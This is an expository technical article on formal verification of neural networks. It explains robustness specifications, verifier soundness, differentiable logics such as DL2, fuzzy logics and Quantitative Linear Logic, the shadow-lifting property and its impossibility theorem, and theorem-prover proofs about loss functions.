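# Formal verification of neural networks and the gap between verified specifications and learned behaviour

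## Networks, training, specifications and proofs

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network meets an exact written requirement, called its specification. Engineers have long verified computer chips this way, along with programs such as the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel. Neural networks are harder to verify because a proof has no designer's reasoning to follow. A computer fits the network to examples rather than a person writing it line by line, and its internal parts seldom represent anything a person could name.

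One of the first attempts to verify a neural network dates from 2010. Interest grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that accurate image classifiers change their output when a picture is altered in ways a person would hardly notice. Two papers in 2017 applied specialised constraint solvers to the problem, and a yearly competition has compared verification tools since 2020. This history comes from *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing network specifications. According to the chapter, more than a hundred verification tools now exist.

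A specification can also enter earlier, as part of the training objective. Either way, there can be a gap between the proved property and the behaviour the network has learned, because a proof covers only the object it is about.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, for example, the input x is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, given as 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The output is ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the predicted class. Layers of simple units compute the output from the input. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Once the layout is fixed, the weights determine everything the network computes. The symbol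 θ usually stands for all the weights together, so the network is written f_θ.

Training is the search for a good θ. It needs a loss L(θ), a single number that measures how badly the network does, with lower numbers being better. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − α ∇L(θ)

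Here α is a small positive number that sets the step length. Suppose there is one weight, θ, and the loss is (θ − 3)². At θ = 0 the slope is −6, so with α = 0.1 the step moves θ to 0.6, and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. Training repeats this many times, usually measuring the loss on a small batch of examples at each step.

Training a neural network is like walking downhill in thick fog. The walker's position stands for the weights and the altitude for the loss. The walker can feel only the slope underfoot and keeps stepping downhill until every direction leads up. That spot may be the bottom of the deepest valley or a hollow halfway up a hillside, and the walker cannot tell which. Either is a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, though a better one may exist further away.

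### Specifications

A low loss on examples is a fact about those examples. A specification covers more: it is a precise logical statement of what the network must do, usually for every input in a stated region. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the form that most tools accept:

for all x: P(x) implies Q(f(x))

The condition P marks out the region of inputs, and Q describes the acceptable outputs.

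The most popular specification is local robustness. Take a picture x₀ that belongs to a known class, and a small tolerance ε. The requirement is:

for all x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε: the highest score in f(x) belongs to the class of x₀

Researchers call this region the ε-ball around x₀, although it is a cube under this distance measure. Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness* includes a worked run with ε set to 0.005, so no pixel may shift by more than half a per cent of the range from black to white. At that setting, the tool proved robustness around both digits it was given.

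The property is difficult to check because it must hold for all pictures in the region, and there are infinitely many. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 pictures, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros, which is too many to test one by one.

Other specifications don't refer to a particular picture. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. It receives five measurements of an approaching aircraft's distance, angles and speed, and picks one of five advisories. Its engineers required, among other things, that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and closing.

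Data alone do not teach a network to satisfy statements like these because, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, robustness covers inputs that are in no data set. In Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training*, the tool could prove a simple network robust for 413 of 500 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, at the smallest of four tolerances. As the tolerance ε grew, the count dropped to 149, then 19, then zero.

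This is why developers also use the specification in training. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which gradient descent minimizes the sum of the ordinary prediction loss and a logical loss. The logical loss is a differentiable number, computed from the specification, that measures how badly the network violates it. The rules for computing this number from the specification's formula make up a differentiable logic.

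### Verifiers and theorem provers

A verifier is a program that takes one trained network and one specification and automatically tries to determine whether the specification holds throughout the region. It can succeed by finding either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region that violates the specification. An attack uses gradients to search only for counterexamples, and failing to find one does not prove that the specification holds.

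Soundness and completeness describe how far to trust a verifier. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) defines a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and as complete if, for any network, it produces one or the other in a finite amount of time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) instead calls a verifier complete when it confirms every property that is true. The first definition is more useful here, because a program that always returned "holds" would be complete under the second.

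A specification either holds or fails, but a verifier cannot always determine which. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* defines a verifier as a function with three values: 1 for proved, −1 for a counterexample found, and 0 for inconclusive. Some inconclusive results come from the verification method itself. Many verifiers use bound propagation to compute a range that is certain to contain the network's output for every input in the region. Let the margin be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the computed range for the margin is 0.3 to 1.1, robustness is proved. If it is −0.2 to 0.9, the result is inconclusive, because some input may give a negative margin or the bounds may just be loose.

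Branch and bound, which splits the region into pieces and bounds each one separately, can make such a method complete. A complete method would eventually reach an answer, but it can still return "unknown" if it runs out of time first. The problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, which means roughly that no known method is fast in every case. Despite years of faster algorithms, hard properties often remain out of reach of a reasonable computing budget, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026).

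The scoring rules of the yearly competition show how the field weighs these outcomes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked thirteen tools on problems that each consist of a network, a specification and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", earned nothing for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

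The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. This is sensible because a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A verdict of "holds" covers infinitely many inputs and has no such quick test. *SoundnessBench* (2024) raises the case in which one tool reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample. The proof may be right, or the tool may have a bug, because a method that is sound in theory can be unsound as implemented.

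In interactive theorem provers such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small trusted core checks every step. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) explains that a theorem in Isabelle is a special type of object that only the core's rules of inference can build, starting from a handful of axioms. A mistake elsewhere in the software may make a proof fail, but it should not be able to create a false theorem.

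Interactive theorem provers work well for general mathematics, such as a theorem about every formula of some logic, but poorly for a particular large network. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest network verified purely inside an interactive theorem prover at a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers had handled networks with up to millions. Large networks are difficult partly because of their size and partly because people using these provers reason about meaningful parts one at a time, and a trained network does not divide into such parts. Researchers therefore tend to use theorem provers for general theory and specialised verifiers for individual networks.

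### What a proof can be about

Chevallier and colleagues give a simple planning problem in which a path must go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the plane and stay outside a disc of radius 0.1 centred at (0.4, 0.4). The straight line between the endpoints passes through the centre of the disc, so the path has to bend.

The computer stores the path as fifty points, one per time step. A finite sequence of states sampled over time like this is a trace. Writing p for the current position and o for the centre of the disc, the specification is:

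□ (0.1 ≤ ‖p − o‖)

The bars stand for ordinary distance, and the box means "now and at every later step of the trace". The simplest version has no network. The two endpoints stay fixed, and gradient steps move the other forty-eight points directly, starting from the straight line with a little random noise. With evenly spaced points and no noise, seven of the fifty would begin inside the disc. In a more complex version, a neural network generates the path and learns to imitate a demonstrated curve while staying out of the disc. The "for all" in this formula ranges over the time steps of a single path. A specification for the network as a whole would need a second "for all" that ranges over the inputs from which it might have to produce a path.

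A proof could be about the loss function, the trained network or a running system, such as a robot that drives the path. A proof about the loss function would guarantee that the loss takes the value for "satisfied" exactly when the formula is true of the points evaluated. A proof about the trained network, treated as a mathematical function, would guarantee that its output meets the specification for every input in the stated region. A proof about the running system would guarantee that the robot keeps out of the disc, provided that its sensors, motors and surroundings stay within the limits the proof assumes.

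None of these guarantees implies the next. A correct loss function does not ensure that training will satisfy the constraint. Chevallier and colleagues proved their loss function correct in Isabelle, but they report that in another demonstration, with limits on velocity in place of the disc, the optimisation reached only a local minimum and did not fully satisfy its constraint. Conversely, if a sound verifier proves a property of the network, the property holds even if the network was trained with a faulty loss.

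Moving from a verified network to a deployed system introduces other problems. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), whose *TorchLean* project is for defining, running and verifying networks inside Lean, warn that a developer can prove a property of one version of a network while the deployed system runs another, because several conversions lie between the two. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is sound for the mathematical network may be unsound for the deployed one. Even a perfect copy of the network is only one component of the system, so Cordeiro and colleagues ask for separate lemmas: one about the network, one that translates its property into the terms of the real problem, and one that derives the behaviour of the whole program.

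Daggitt and colleagues do this for a simulated car that a neural network steers along a straight road 6 units wide, with a cross-wind and an imperfect position sensor. They prove, for the whole system, that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

The verifier proves a much narrower claim. Let x be the current sensor reading and y the previous one, both measured from the middle of the road. Whenever both lie between −3.25 and 3.25 (half the road plus the sensor error), the network's output plus 2x − y must lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. This inequality does not model the wind or the car's motion. A proof in Agda, another interactive theorem prover, uses induction over time to show that a network satisfying the inequality keeps the car on the road, provided the assumptions hold. If a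 gust shifts the wind speed by 2, the network still satisfies the inequality, but the car may leave the road.

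## Turning a logical formula into a loss function

The car's steering network is required to satisfy −1.25 < s < 1.25, where s is the network's output plus 2x − y. A verifier can work with this statement directly, but gradient descent cannot, because a statement that is either true or false has no slope. If s moves from 1.5 to 1.4, for example, the statement is still false. Training therefore requires a number that falls as s approaches the permitted range.

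A differentiable logic builds this number by following the structure of the formula. It gives each comparison a value, then combines the values with one arithmetic operation for "and", another for "or", and so on up to the whole formula. The result L depends on the network's outputs, and the outputs depend on the weights, so the chain rule of calculus yields a gradient for every weight. For a formula about two outputs u and v, the gradient for a weight w is:

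∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂w) + (∂L/∂v)(∂v/∂w)

The pair (∂L/∂u, ∂L/∂v) determines how much each output contributes to the weight update. If one entry is zero, that output contributes nothing.

The words "for all x" need separate treatment, and *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović et al., 2019), one of the first differentiable logics made for deep learning, handles them outside the logic. It runs an attack called projected gradient descent, which takes gradient steps on the input and moves it back into the region whenever it leaves. Training then lowers the loss at the input the attack finds, so the rest of the translation concerns a single input.

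### Comparisons

DL2 turns t ≤ t′ into the amount by which t exceeds t′, or zero if it does not exceed it:

L(t ≤ t′) = max(t − t′, 0)

With s = 1.5, the comparison s ≤ 1.25 has the value 0.25, and −1.25 ≤ s has the value 0. An equation t = t′ is treated as t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t together, so its value is |t − t′|. A strict inequality adds a fixed penalty when the two sides are equal. This penalty makes the value correct at the boundary, but it doesn't guide training because it has no slope.

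Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), the newest of the logics here, omits the cut at zero and uses the difference t − t′. In the car example, the upper limit still has the value 0.25, but the lower limit now has the value −2.75. A negative value shows how far the requirement is from failing.

Fuzzy logics are much older than deep learning. They give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and they usually have no comparisons at all. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, proposed a common language in which all these logics can be defined, and added a fuzzy comparison. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, adapted it to arbitrary real numbers:

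truth(t ≤ t′) = 1 − max(t − t′, 0) / (|t| + |t′|)

This measures the violation relative to the size of the numbers. The false statements 21 ≤ 20 and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 both get a truth value of about 0.976, while DL2 gives them losses of 1 and 1,000. But if t is positive and t′ is zero or negative, the fraction always equals 1, so the truth value and the gradient are both 0.

The choice of comparison alone can substantially change the outcome of training. Flinkow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on a specification with a single comparison, which requires that no output probability change by more than 0.1 when no pixel changes by more than 0.4. They then attacked the networks and measured the share of test images for which the attack found no counterexample, which they call constraint security. It was 0.02% without a logical loss, 80.8% with DL2's comparison and 93.5% with the fuzzy one.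 On Fashion-MNIST, DL2 reached 58.1% and the fuzzy comparison 86.9%. Both comparisons lowered prediction accuracy, the fuzzy one more. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 89.8% to 79.2% with DL2 and to 75.2% with the fuzzy comparison.

### And, or, not

The table gives the usual connectives. Here a and b are the values of the two parts, r and p are positive constants that the user chooses, and log is the natural logarithm.

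| Logic | Range of values | Counts as true | a and b | a or b | not a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 to ∞ | 0 | a + b | a · b | rewrite the formula |
| Gödel (fuzzy) | 0 to 1 | 1 | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − a |
| Łukasiewicz (fuzzy) | 0 to 1 | 1 | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 1 − a |
| Product (fuzzy) | 0 to 1 | 1 | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 − a |
| Yager (fuzzy) | 0 to 1 | 1 | max(0, 1 − ((1 − a)^r + (1 − b)^r)^(1/r)) | min(1, (a^r + b^r)^(1/r)) | 1 − a |
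| Traditional temporal robustness | −∞ to ∞ | 0 or more | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | −a |
| QLL | −∞ to ∞ | 0 or less | (1/p) log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) | −(1/p) log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)) | −a |

Lower values are better in DL2 and QLL, but higher values are better in the fuzzy logics and temporal robustness. Training therefore minimises one minus the truth value for the fuzzy logics, and negative robustness in the temporal case.

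DL2's operations follow from its range. Its values are never negative, so the sum of two values is zero only if both are zero, and their product is zero if either is. Fischer and colleagues use this to prove that the loss of a formula is zero exactly when the formula is true at the point in question. Negation cannot be computed in the same way, because every true statement has the value 0, whether it holds narrowly or by a wide margin, and this value is not enough to determine how false the opposite statement is. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) likewise attributes the missing negation to the range. DL2 therefore rewrites the formula first. "Not (A and B)" becomes "not A, or not B", and this continues until each "not" applies to a single comparison, which is then reversed, so that "not (t ≤ t′)" becomes t′ < t.

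The fuzzy conjunctions are all t-norms. A t-norm is a function on truth values that doesn't depend on the order or grouping of its arguments, never decreases when an argument increases, and leaves a truth value unchanged when combining it with complete truth. Each t-norm has a matching disjunction, obtained by negating the parts, taking their conjunction and negating the result. Yager's conjunction equals Łukasiewicz's when its parameter r is 1, and approaches Gödel's minimum as r grows.

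These conjunctions are easier to compare as losses, so let a and b now be the two violations, that is, one minus each truth value. Łukasiewicz's loss is then min(1, a + b), which is DL2's sum capped at 1. The cap makes the gradient zero whenever the violations add up to more than 1. Fischer and colleagues give the example of two numbers that should both equal 1 and start at 0.2. Each violation is 0.8, so the sum is 1.6, the gradient of Łukasiewicz's loss is (0, 0), and training can't leave the starting point. DL2's loss is the full 1.6, and its gradient pushes both numbers upwards.

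The product's loss for violations a and b is a + b − ab, with gradient (1 − b, 1 − a). This loss is not clipped, but its gradient shrinks as the violations grow, so the training signal is weakest when the network most needs correcting. When both violations are 0.9, the gradient is only (0.1, 0.1).

A fuzzy truth value is not a probability. If two independent events each have probability 0.5, both happen with probability 0.25. The product conjunction also gives 0.25, but Gödel's minimum gives 0.5 and Łukasiewicz's conjunction gives 0. Some systems, such as Semantic Loss, do use probabilities. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) compares Semantic Loss with fuzzy losses built on the product and finds it similar enough to share many of their practical problems. Exact probabilistic inference also takes time exponential in the size of the fully written-out formula, so these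 systems need special compilation techniques for larger problems.

Signal temporal logic is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its robustness measure gives each moment a value, which is positive when the requirement holds with some margin. "Always" is a conjunction over time, so it takes the minimum of these values, while "eventually" is a disjunction and takes the maximum. For the path that must avoid a disc of radius 0.1, the value at each step is the distance from the centre minus 0.1. The path starts as a straight line of fifty evenly spaced points, and the lowest value, about −0.09, is at the point nearest the centre. Seven points lie inside the disc, but the minimum depends only on this one, so the first gradient step moves only that point.

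Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem, and they designed a new conjunction to cure it. Let m be the smallest of the robustness values ρ₁, …, ρₙ, and let dᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m. A constant ν sets how closely the result follows the minimum. The conjunction is:

- if m < 0: the sum of m · e^(dᵢ) · e^(νdᵢ), divided by the sum of e^(νdᵢ)
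- if m > 0: the sum of ρᵢ · e^(−νdᵢ), divided by the sum of e^(−νdᵢ)
- if m = 0: zero

Both fractions are weighted averages in which the smallest value has weight 1 and larger values have smaller weights. In the negative case, the formula first maps each value into the range between m and zero, so a large positive value can't outweigh a failure and make the result positive.

QLL's "and" uses a simpler smooth maximum, log-sum-exp. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that a logic for training should use operations that losses already contain, and log-sum-exp is one of them. The exponentials make the larger value dominate the sum, and the logarithm returns the result to the original scale. As the hardness constant p grows, "and" approaches the exact maximum and "or" the exact minimum. Other papers use a smoothing parameter γ = 1/p, so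 a smaller γ gives a closer approximation.

QLL also keeps addition as a second conjunction. The idea of having two conjunctions comes from linear logic, a 1980s refinement of classical logic that treats statements as resources a proof may not freely copy or discard. The training experiments use the smooth maximum instead.

### Implication

"If A then B" has no single numerical counterpart. In classical logic it means "not A, or B", which DL2 can translate directly. Suppose the rule is "if the score for cat is at least 0.1, the score for dog must be at least the score for frog", and the network gives cat 0.6, dog 0.1 and frog 0.2. The cat score exceeds its threshold by 0.5 and the dog score falls short of the frog score by 0.1. DL2 multiplies these amounts to get a loss of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The gradient is 0.5 for the frog score, −0.5 for the dog score and 0.1 for the cat score. Training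 will mostly raise the dog score and lower the frog score, but it will also lower the cat score a little, because a false premise makes the implication true.

Fuzzy logics can define "a implies b" in two ways. One keeps the classical definition, "not a, or b", which gives the Reichenbach implication, 1 − a + ab, when "and" is the product. The other defines the implication as the largest truth value t for which "a and t" is no truer than b. Both definitions can produce Łukasiewicz's implication, min(1, 1 − a + b).

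QLL gives an implication the value b − a, the conclusion's value minus the premise's, which is zero or less when the conclusion is at least as true as the premise. This differs from the everyday meaning of implication. If the premise has the value −1 and the conclusion −0.5, both are true, but the implication has the value 0.5 and counts as false because the conclusion is less true than the premise. Comparing values in this way also lets QLL treat a comparison between two numbers as an implication.

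Reichenbach's implication looks best in theory. When the premise is true, its gradient raises the truth value of the conclusion, and when the conclusion is false, its gradient lowers that of the premise. This matches the two classical patterns of inference, modus ponens and modus tollens, and Flinkow and colleagues found no other implication in their comparison that follows both closely. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ten rules like the one about cats, dogs and frogs. With Reichenbach's implication, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 13.1%, not far above guessing. The networks had learned to satisfy the rules by giving low scores to the classes in the premises, even when those classes were correct. With Łukasiewicz's implication, the attack failed on 97.1% of test images, but accuracy was 18.7%. With DL2, the attack failed on only 61.7%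 of test images, though accuracy rose slightly, to 65.5%.

A logical loss can push the network to satisfy a formula in a way nobody intended. An implication is especially prone to this because a false premise satisfies it just as well as a true conclusion.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two outputs, u and v, and the specification is "u ≤ 1 and v ≤ 1". If u = 1.5 and v = 1.4, the outputs exceed their limits by 0.5 and 0.4.

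The exact maximum of the violations is 0.5, with gradient (1, 0). DL2 gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, with gradient (1, 1). For QLL with p = 5 the value is:

(1/5) log(e^(2.5) + e^(2)) = (1/5) log(12.18 + 7.39) = 0.595

The gradient of the smooth maximum with respect to each part is that part's share of the sum of exponentials. The share is 12.18/19.57 = 0.62 for u and 7.39/19.57 = 0.38 for v. The shares always add up to 1, and the worse violation gets the larger share.

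Now suppose training has brought the outputs down to u = 0.5 and v = 0.6. Both requirements then hold, with margins of 0.5 and 0.4. The next table compares the two situations. It includes Varnai and Dimarogonas's conjunction with ν = 3, the value they used in their simulations, and with the sign reversed so that lower is better.

| Conjunction | Loss at u = 1.5, v = 1.4 | Gradient | Loss at u = 0.5, v = 0.6 | Gradient |
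|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | 0.5 | (1, 0) | −0.4 | (0, 1) |
| DL2 | 0.9 | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 0.468 | (0.80, 0.17) | −0.432 | (0.16, 0.88) |
| QLL, p = 5 | 0.595 | (0.62, 0.38) | −0.305 | (0.38, 0.62) |

DL2's gradient vanishes as soon as both requirements hold, which seems reasonable if the aim is only to repair violations. But the attack also needs a gradient, because it usually starts from an input where the specification holds and has to find a nearby one where it fails. If the loss is flat around the starting point, the attack has no direction to follow. QLL's loss still slopes there, more steeply with respect to v, the output closer to its limit.

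A smaller hardness p spreads the gradient more evenly but makes the smooth maximum less accurate. At p = 100, the smooth maximum of 0.5 and 0.4 is almost exactly 0.5, but the gradient share for v drops to about 0.00005, so in practice the shadowing problem returns. When n parts have equal values, the smooth maximum exceeds the exact one by (log n)/p. For the path with fifty time steps and p = 5, this error could reach 0.78, nearly eight times the radius of the disc. Keeping it below 0.01 would require a p of about 390.

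### Why no conjunction has every desirable property

Three properties seem natural for "and". It should be idempotent, so that "A and A" has the same value as A. It should be associative, so that "(A and B) and C" has the same value as "A and (B and C)". It should also be shadow-lifting, meaning that improving any one part always improves the value of the whole, so every part contributes to the gradient.

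No binary operation on the real numbers has all three. The result goes back to a remark by Varnai and Dimarogonas and has a short proof. Write A(a, b) for the operation, suppose it has all three properties, take two different numbers a and b, and let c = A(a, b). Then:

A(a, c) = A(a, A(a, b)) = A(A(a, a), b) = A(a, b)

The middle step uses associativity and the last uses idempotence, so replacing b with c in the second place leaves the value unchanged. In a shadow-lifting operation, any change to one part changes the value, so c must equal b. Grouping the other way gives A(c, b) = A(A(a, b), b) = A(a, A(b, b)) = A(a, b), so c must also equal a by the same reasoning. This is a contradiction, because a and b are different.

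An idempotent and associative operation ignores how many times a value is repeated. It gives {1, 1, 1.1} and {1, 1.1, 1.1} the same value because both reduce to {1, 1.1}. If higher is better, the second set ought to score higher, since it has two improved parts instead of one.

Some papers leave idempotence out of the theorem. Flinkow and colleagues, for example, write that no conjunction can be both associative and shadow-lifting. DL2's sum is a counterexample, since it is associative and their comparison correctly lists it as shadow-lifting.

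Each logic lacks at least one of the three properties:

- The exact maximum and minimum, and therefore Gödel logic and traditional robustness, are not shadow-lifting.
- DL2's sum is not idempotent. A requirement that appears twice counts double.
- The product is not idempotent either, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- Łukasiewicz's conjunction and Yager's (for finite r) are neither idempotent nor shadow-lifting.
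- Varnai and Dimarogonas's conjunction is not associative, so the program must combine all the parts of a conjunction at once.
- QLL's smooth maximum is not idempotent, but the error is at most (log 2)/p for two parts.

QLL's error is small, about 0.14 with p = 5, but it can still change whether a formula counts as true. If u and v are both 0.9, each requirement holds by 0.1, yet the smooth "and" has the value 0.04, which counts as a violation. The smooth "or" can make the dangerous error of accepting a false formula. If two requirements both fail by 0.1, its value is −0.04, which counts as true. The theorem linking QLL's values to the truth of the formula therefore holds only in the limit of infinite p, as Flinkow and colleagues state in their 2026 paper on QLL.

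Shadow-lifting has a weaker and a stronger definition. Varnai and Dimarogonas use the weaker one, which requires a positive gradient only where all the parts have the same nonzero value. Their conjunction meets it but not the stronger definition used in the proof above. In the worked example, if u stays at 1.5, the loss rises from 0.462 to 0.485 even though v improves from 1.3 to 1.0. Varnai and Dimarogonas knew about this and showed that it is unavoidable for any conjunction with all six of their properties, which include idempotence and independence of scale. The impossibility theorem still holds under the weaker definition if the operation is smooth where the parts are equal and treats them alike. Combining a with a slightly larger b then gives a value about halfway between them. Combining a with that value gives one about a quarter of the way from a to b, but associativity and idempotence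 require the same value again.

They also prove that no conjunction can be idempotent, smooth everywhere and correct in its sign. If one part is zero and the other positive, the result must be zero, because it has to change sign along with the first part. The conjunction A is therefore flat along both axes at (0, 0). If A is smooth, it changes by much less than ε when both parts go from 0 to a small ε, but idempotence requires A(ε, ε) = ε. Their own conjunction has a kink at such points. QLL's is smooth everywhere, which is possible because it lacks the other two properties at finite p.

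*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) formalises most of these logics in the Rocq theorem prover and fills gaps in earlier proofs about shadow-lifting.

### Does shadow-lifting matter in practice?

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested their conjunction on a simulated robot that had to visit each of two nearby regions at least once every four seconds. The learning method scored random variations of the controller. In the successful runs, the new conjunction satisfied the task 20 to 25% sooner than the plain minimum. Without any initial hint about the route, however, it found a feasible solution in only 60% of 25 runs, compared with 84% for the plain minimum. An older conjunction based on averages, which is also shadow-lifting, succeeded in 48%. With a weak hint, its success rate was 28%, while the other two reached 100%. Shadow-lifting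 may speed up learning, but on this evidence it doesn't make a good result more likely.

In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues found no advantage from shadow-lifting. They trained a classifier of German traffic signs on a specification built from "and" and "or", which requires the total probability of each of six groups of signs, such as speed limits or danger signs, to be at most 0.02 or at least 0.98. This is meant to make errors milder, so that a network that misreads one speed limit at least picks another speed limit. Constraint security was 63.6% without a logical loss. It rose to 88.6% with DL2 and 92.8% with the product, the two shadow-lifting conjunctions, and to 93.1% with Yager, 93.6% with Gödel and 94.2% with Łukasiewicz.

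They conclude from all their experiments that shadow-lifting and the other theoretical properties matter less than strong derivatives. The traffic-sign results support their doubts about the theoretical properties but not their preference for strong derivatives. DL2 has the strongest derivatives of the five conjunctions by their own analysis, yet it scored lowest, and the highest-scoring conjunction has a gradient of zero on half of its domain. They also consider the product unsuitable for learning because its derivatives are weak, but Fischer and colleagues cite work from 2018 that found multiplication the best of the standard t-norms for gradient descent.

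The 2026 paper by Flinkow and colleagues, which shares two authors with the comparison, reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that fuzzy logics consistently do worse than shadow-lifting ones and takes this to confirm Varnai and Dimarogonas's hypothesis. One reason for the different result is a stricter test. An attack that uses a poor loss misses counterexamples, so a logic can look good because its own attack is weak. For digit classifiers trained with Gödel logic on one robustness property, the attack built from Gödel logic failed on 94.7% of test images, while an attack on the same networks with QLL's loss failed on 0.3%. The differences of one or two points between conjunctions in the traffic-sign experiment are therefore weak evidence. The later study also ran a verifier on the networks, and QLL did best on that test.

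Even so, the 2026 experiments can't isolate the effect of shadow-lifting, as the paper acknowledges, because the logics differ in their range of values as well as their connectives. One property in the study only compares a score with a threshold and has no "and" or "or", so shadow-lifting can't affect the result. QLL and temporal robustness still did much better than DL2 on it, with 93.4% of the tested digits verified compared with 24.2%. The product's results also suggest that the range of values matters. The product is shadow-lifting, but its values lie between 0 and 1, and it performed about as well as the other fuzzy logics.

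Range cannot be the whole explanation either, because temporal robustness has the same range as QLL but did much worse on another robustness property. The paper suggests that the cause may be its gradients, which deviate further from those of the exact maximum than QLL's do.

Part of DL2's deficit may also come from how the experiments search for counterexamples. Both studies have the attack maximise the loss of the specification, but DL2's loss is flat wherever the specification holds, so it gives the attack no direction to follow there. Fischer and colleagues originally had the attack minimise the loss of the negated specification. If u = 0.5 and the limit is 1, the negation "u > 1" has a loss of 0.5 and a gradient that pushes u towards the limit.

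The overall size of the gradients probably explains little. Both studies rescale the logical loss during training to keep its gradient in proportion to the prediction loss's, which largely cancels any uniform difference between logics. The logics still differ in where their gradients vanish and how they divide the gradient between the parts of a formula. A cleaner test of shadow-lifting would keep the comparisons, the range and the attack fixed and replace only the exact maximum with a smooth one.

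## What a theorem prover proves about a loss function

Comparisons between logics assume that the training program computes each logic's formulas correctly. Programmers usually write this code by hand, and mistakes are easy to miss because a faulty loss still produces numbers and gradients. *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (Chevallier and Whyte, 2022) examines the code behind an earlier method by Craig Innes and Ram Ramamoorthy for training robot movements with temporal logic. The code computed "not equal" differently from the definition in their paper, and it had no loss for the operator "until", although their paper defined one.

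Chevallier and Whyte therefore used Isabelle to define the logic and its loss, prove theorems about them, and generate the training code. In 2025 Chevallier and colleagues rebuilt the system to work on tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays of numbers that deep-learning software uses. The same experiments then ran at least ten times faster.

### A temporal logic and its loss

The logic is linear temporal logic on finite traces. A formula is true or false at a given step of a trace, and its truth may depend on later steps. The definitions therefore have to cover the last step, which has no step after it. For example, "next A" has a strong version that is false at the last step and a weak version that is true there.

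The loss uses the same smooth maximum and minimum as QLL, with γ = 1/p:

smax(a, b) = γ ln(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ))

smin(a, b) = −smax(−a, −b)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Zero stands for true, and the temporal operators move along the trace one step at a time.

| Formula | True at the current step when | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | a is at most b | smax(a − b, 0) |
| a ≠ b | a and b differ | e^(−(a − b)²/(2γ²)) |
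| A and B | both hold | smax(loss of A, loss of B) |
| A or B | at least one holds | smin(loss of A, loss of B) |
| strong next A | a next step exists and A holds there | loss of A one step later; 1 at the last step |
| weak next A | A holds at the next step, or there is none | loss of A one step later; 0 at the last step |
| always A | A holds now and at every later step | smax(loss of A now, loss of "always A" one step later); the trace ends with a 0 |
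| eventually A | A holds now or at some later step | smin(loss of A now, loss of "eventually A" one step later); the trace ends with a 1 |
| A until B | A holds at every step before B first does, or throughout if B never does | smin(loss of B now, smax(loss of A now, loss of "A until B" one step later)); the trace ends with a 0 |

A strict comparison a < b means "a ≤ b and a ≠ b". As in DL2, a separate function handles negation by rewriting the formula, and Chevallier and colleagues prove that the rewritten formula is equivalent to the negation of the original. If negation were a basic operator, they could not have defined the loss by simple recursion on the formula, which their proofs by induction require.

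### The theorems

The soundness theorem has two parts, which hold for every formula, trace and starting step:

- When γ = 0, the loss is never negative.
- The loss tends to 0 as γ tends to 0 if and only if the formula is true of the trace.

The proof begins at γ = 0, where smax and smin are the ordinary maximum and minimum. For two non-negative numbers, the maximum is 0 exactly when both are 0, which matches "and", and the minimum is 0 exactly when at least one of them is, which matches "or". Induction on the formula and along the trace extends this to every operator. The proof then shows that the loss is continuous in γ at 0, so its limit equals its value there.

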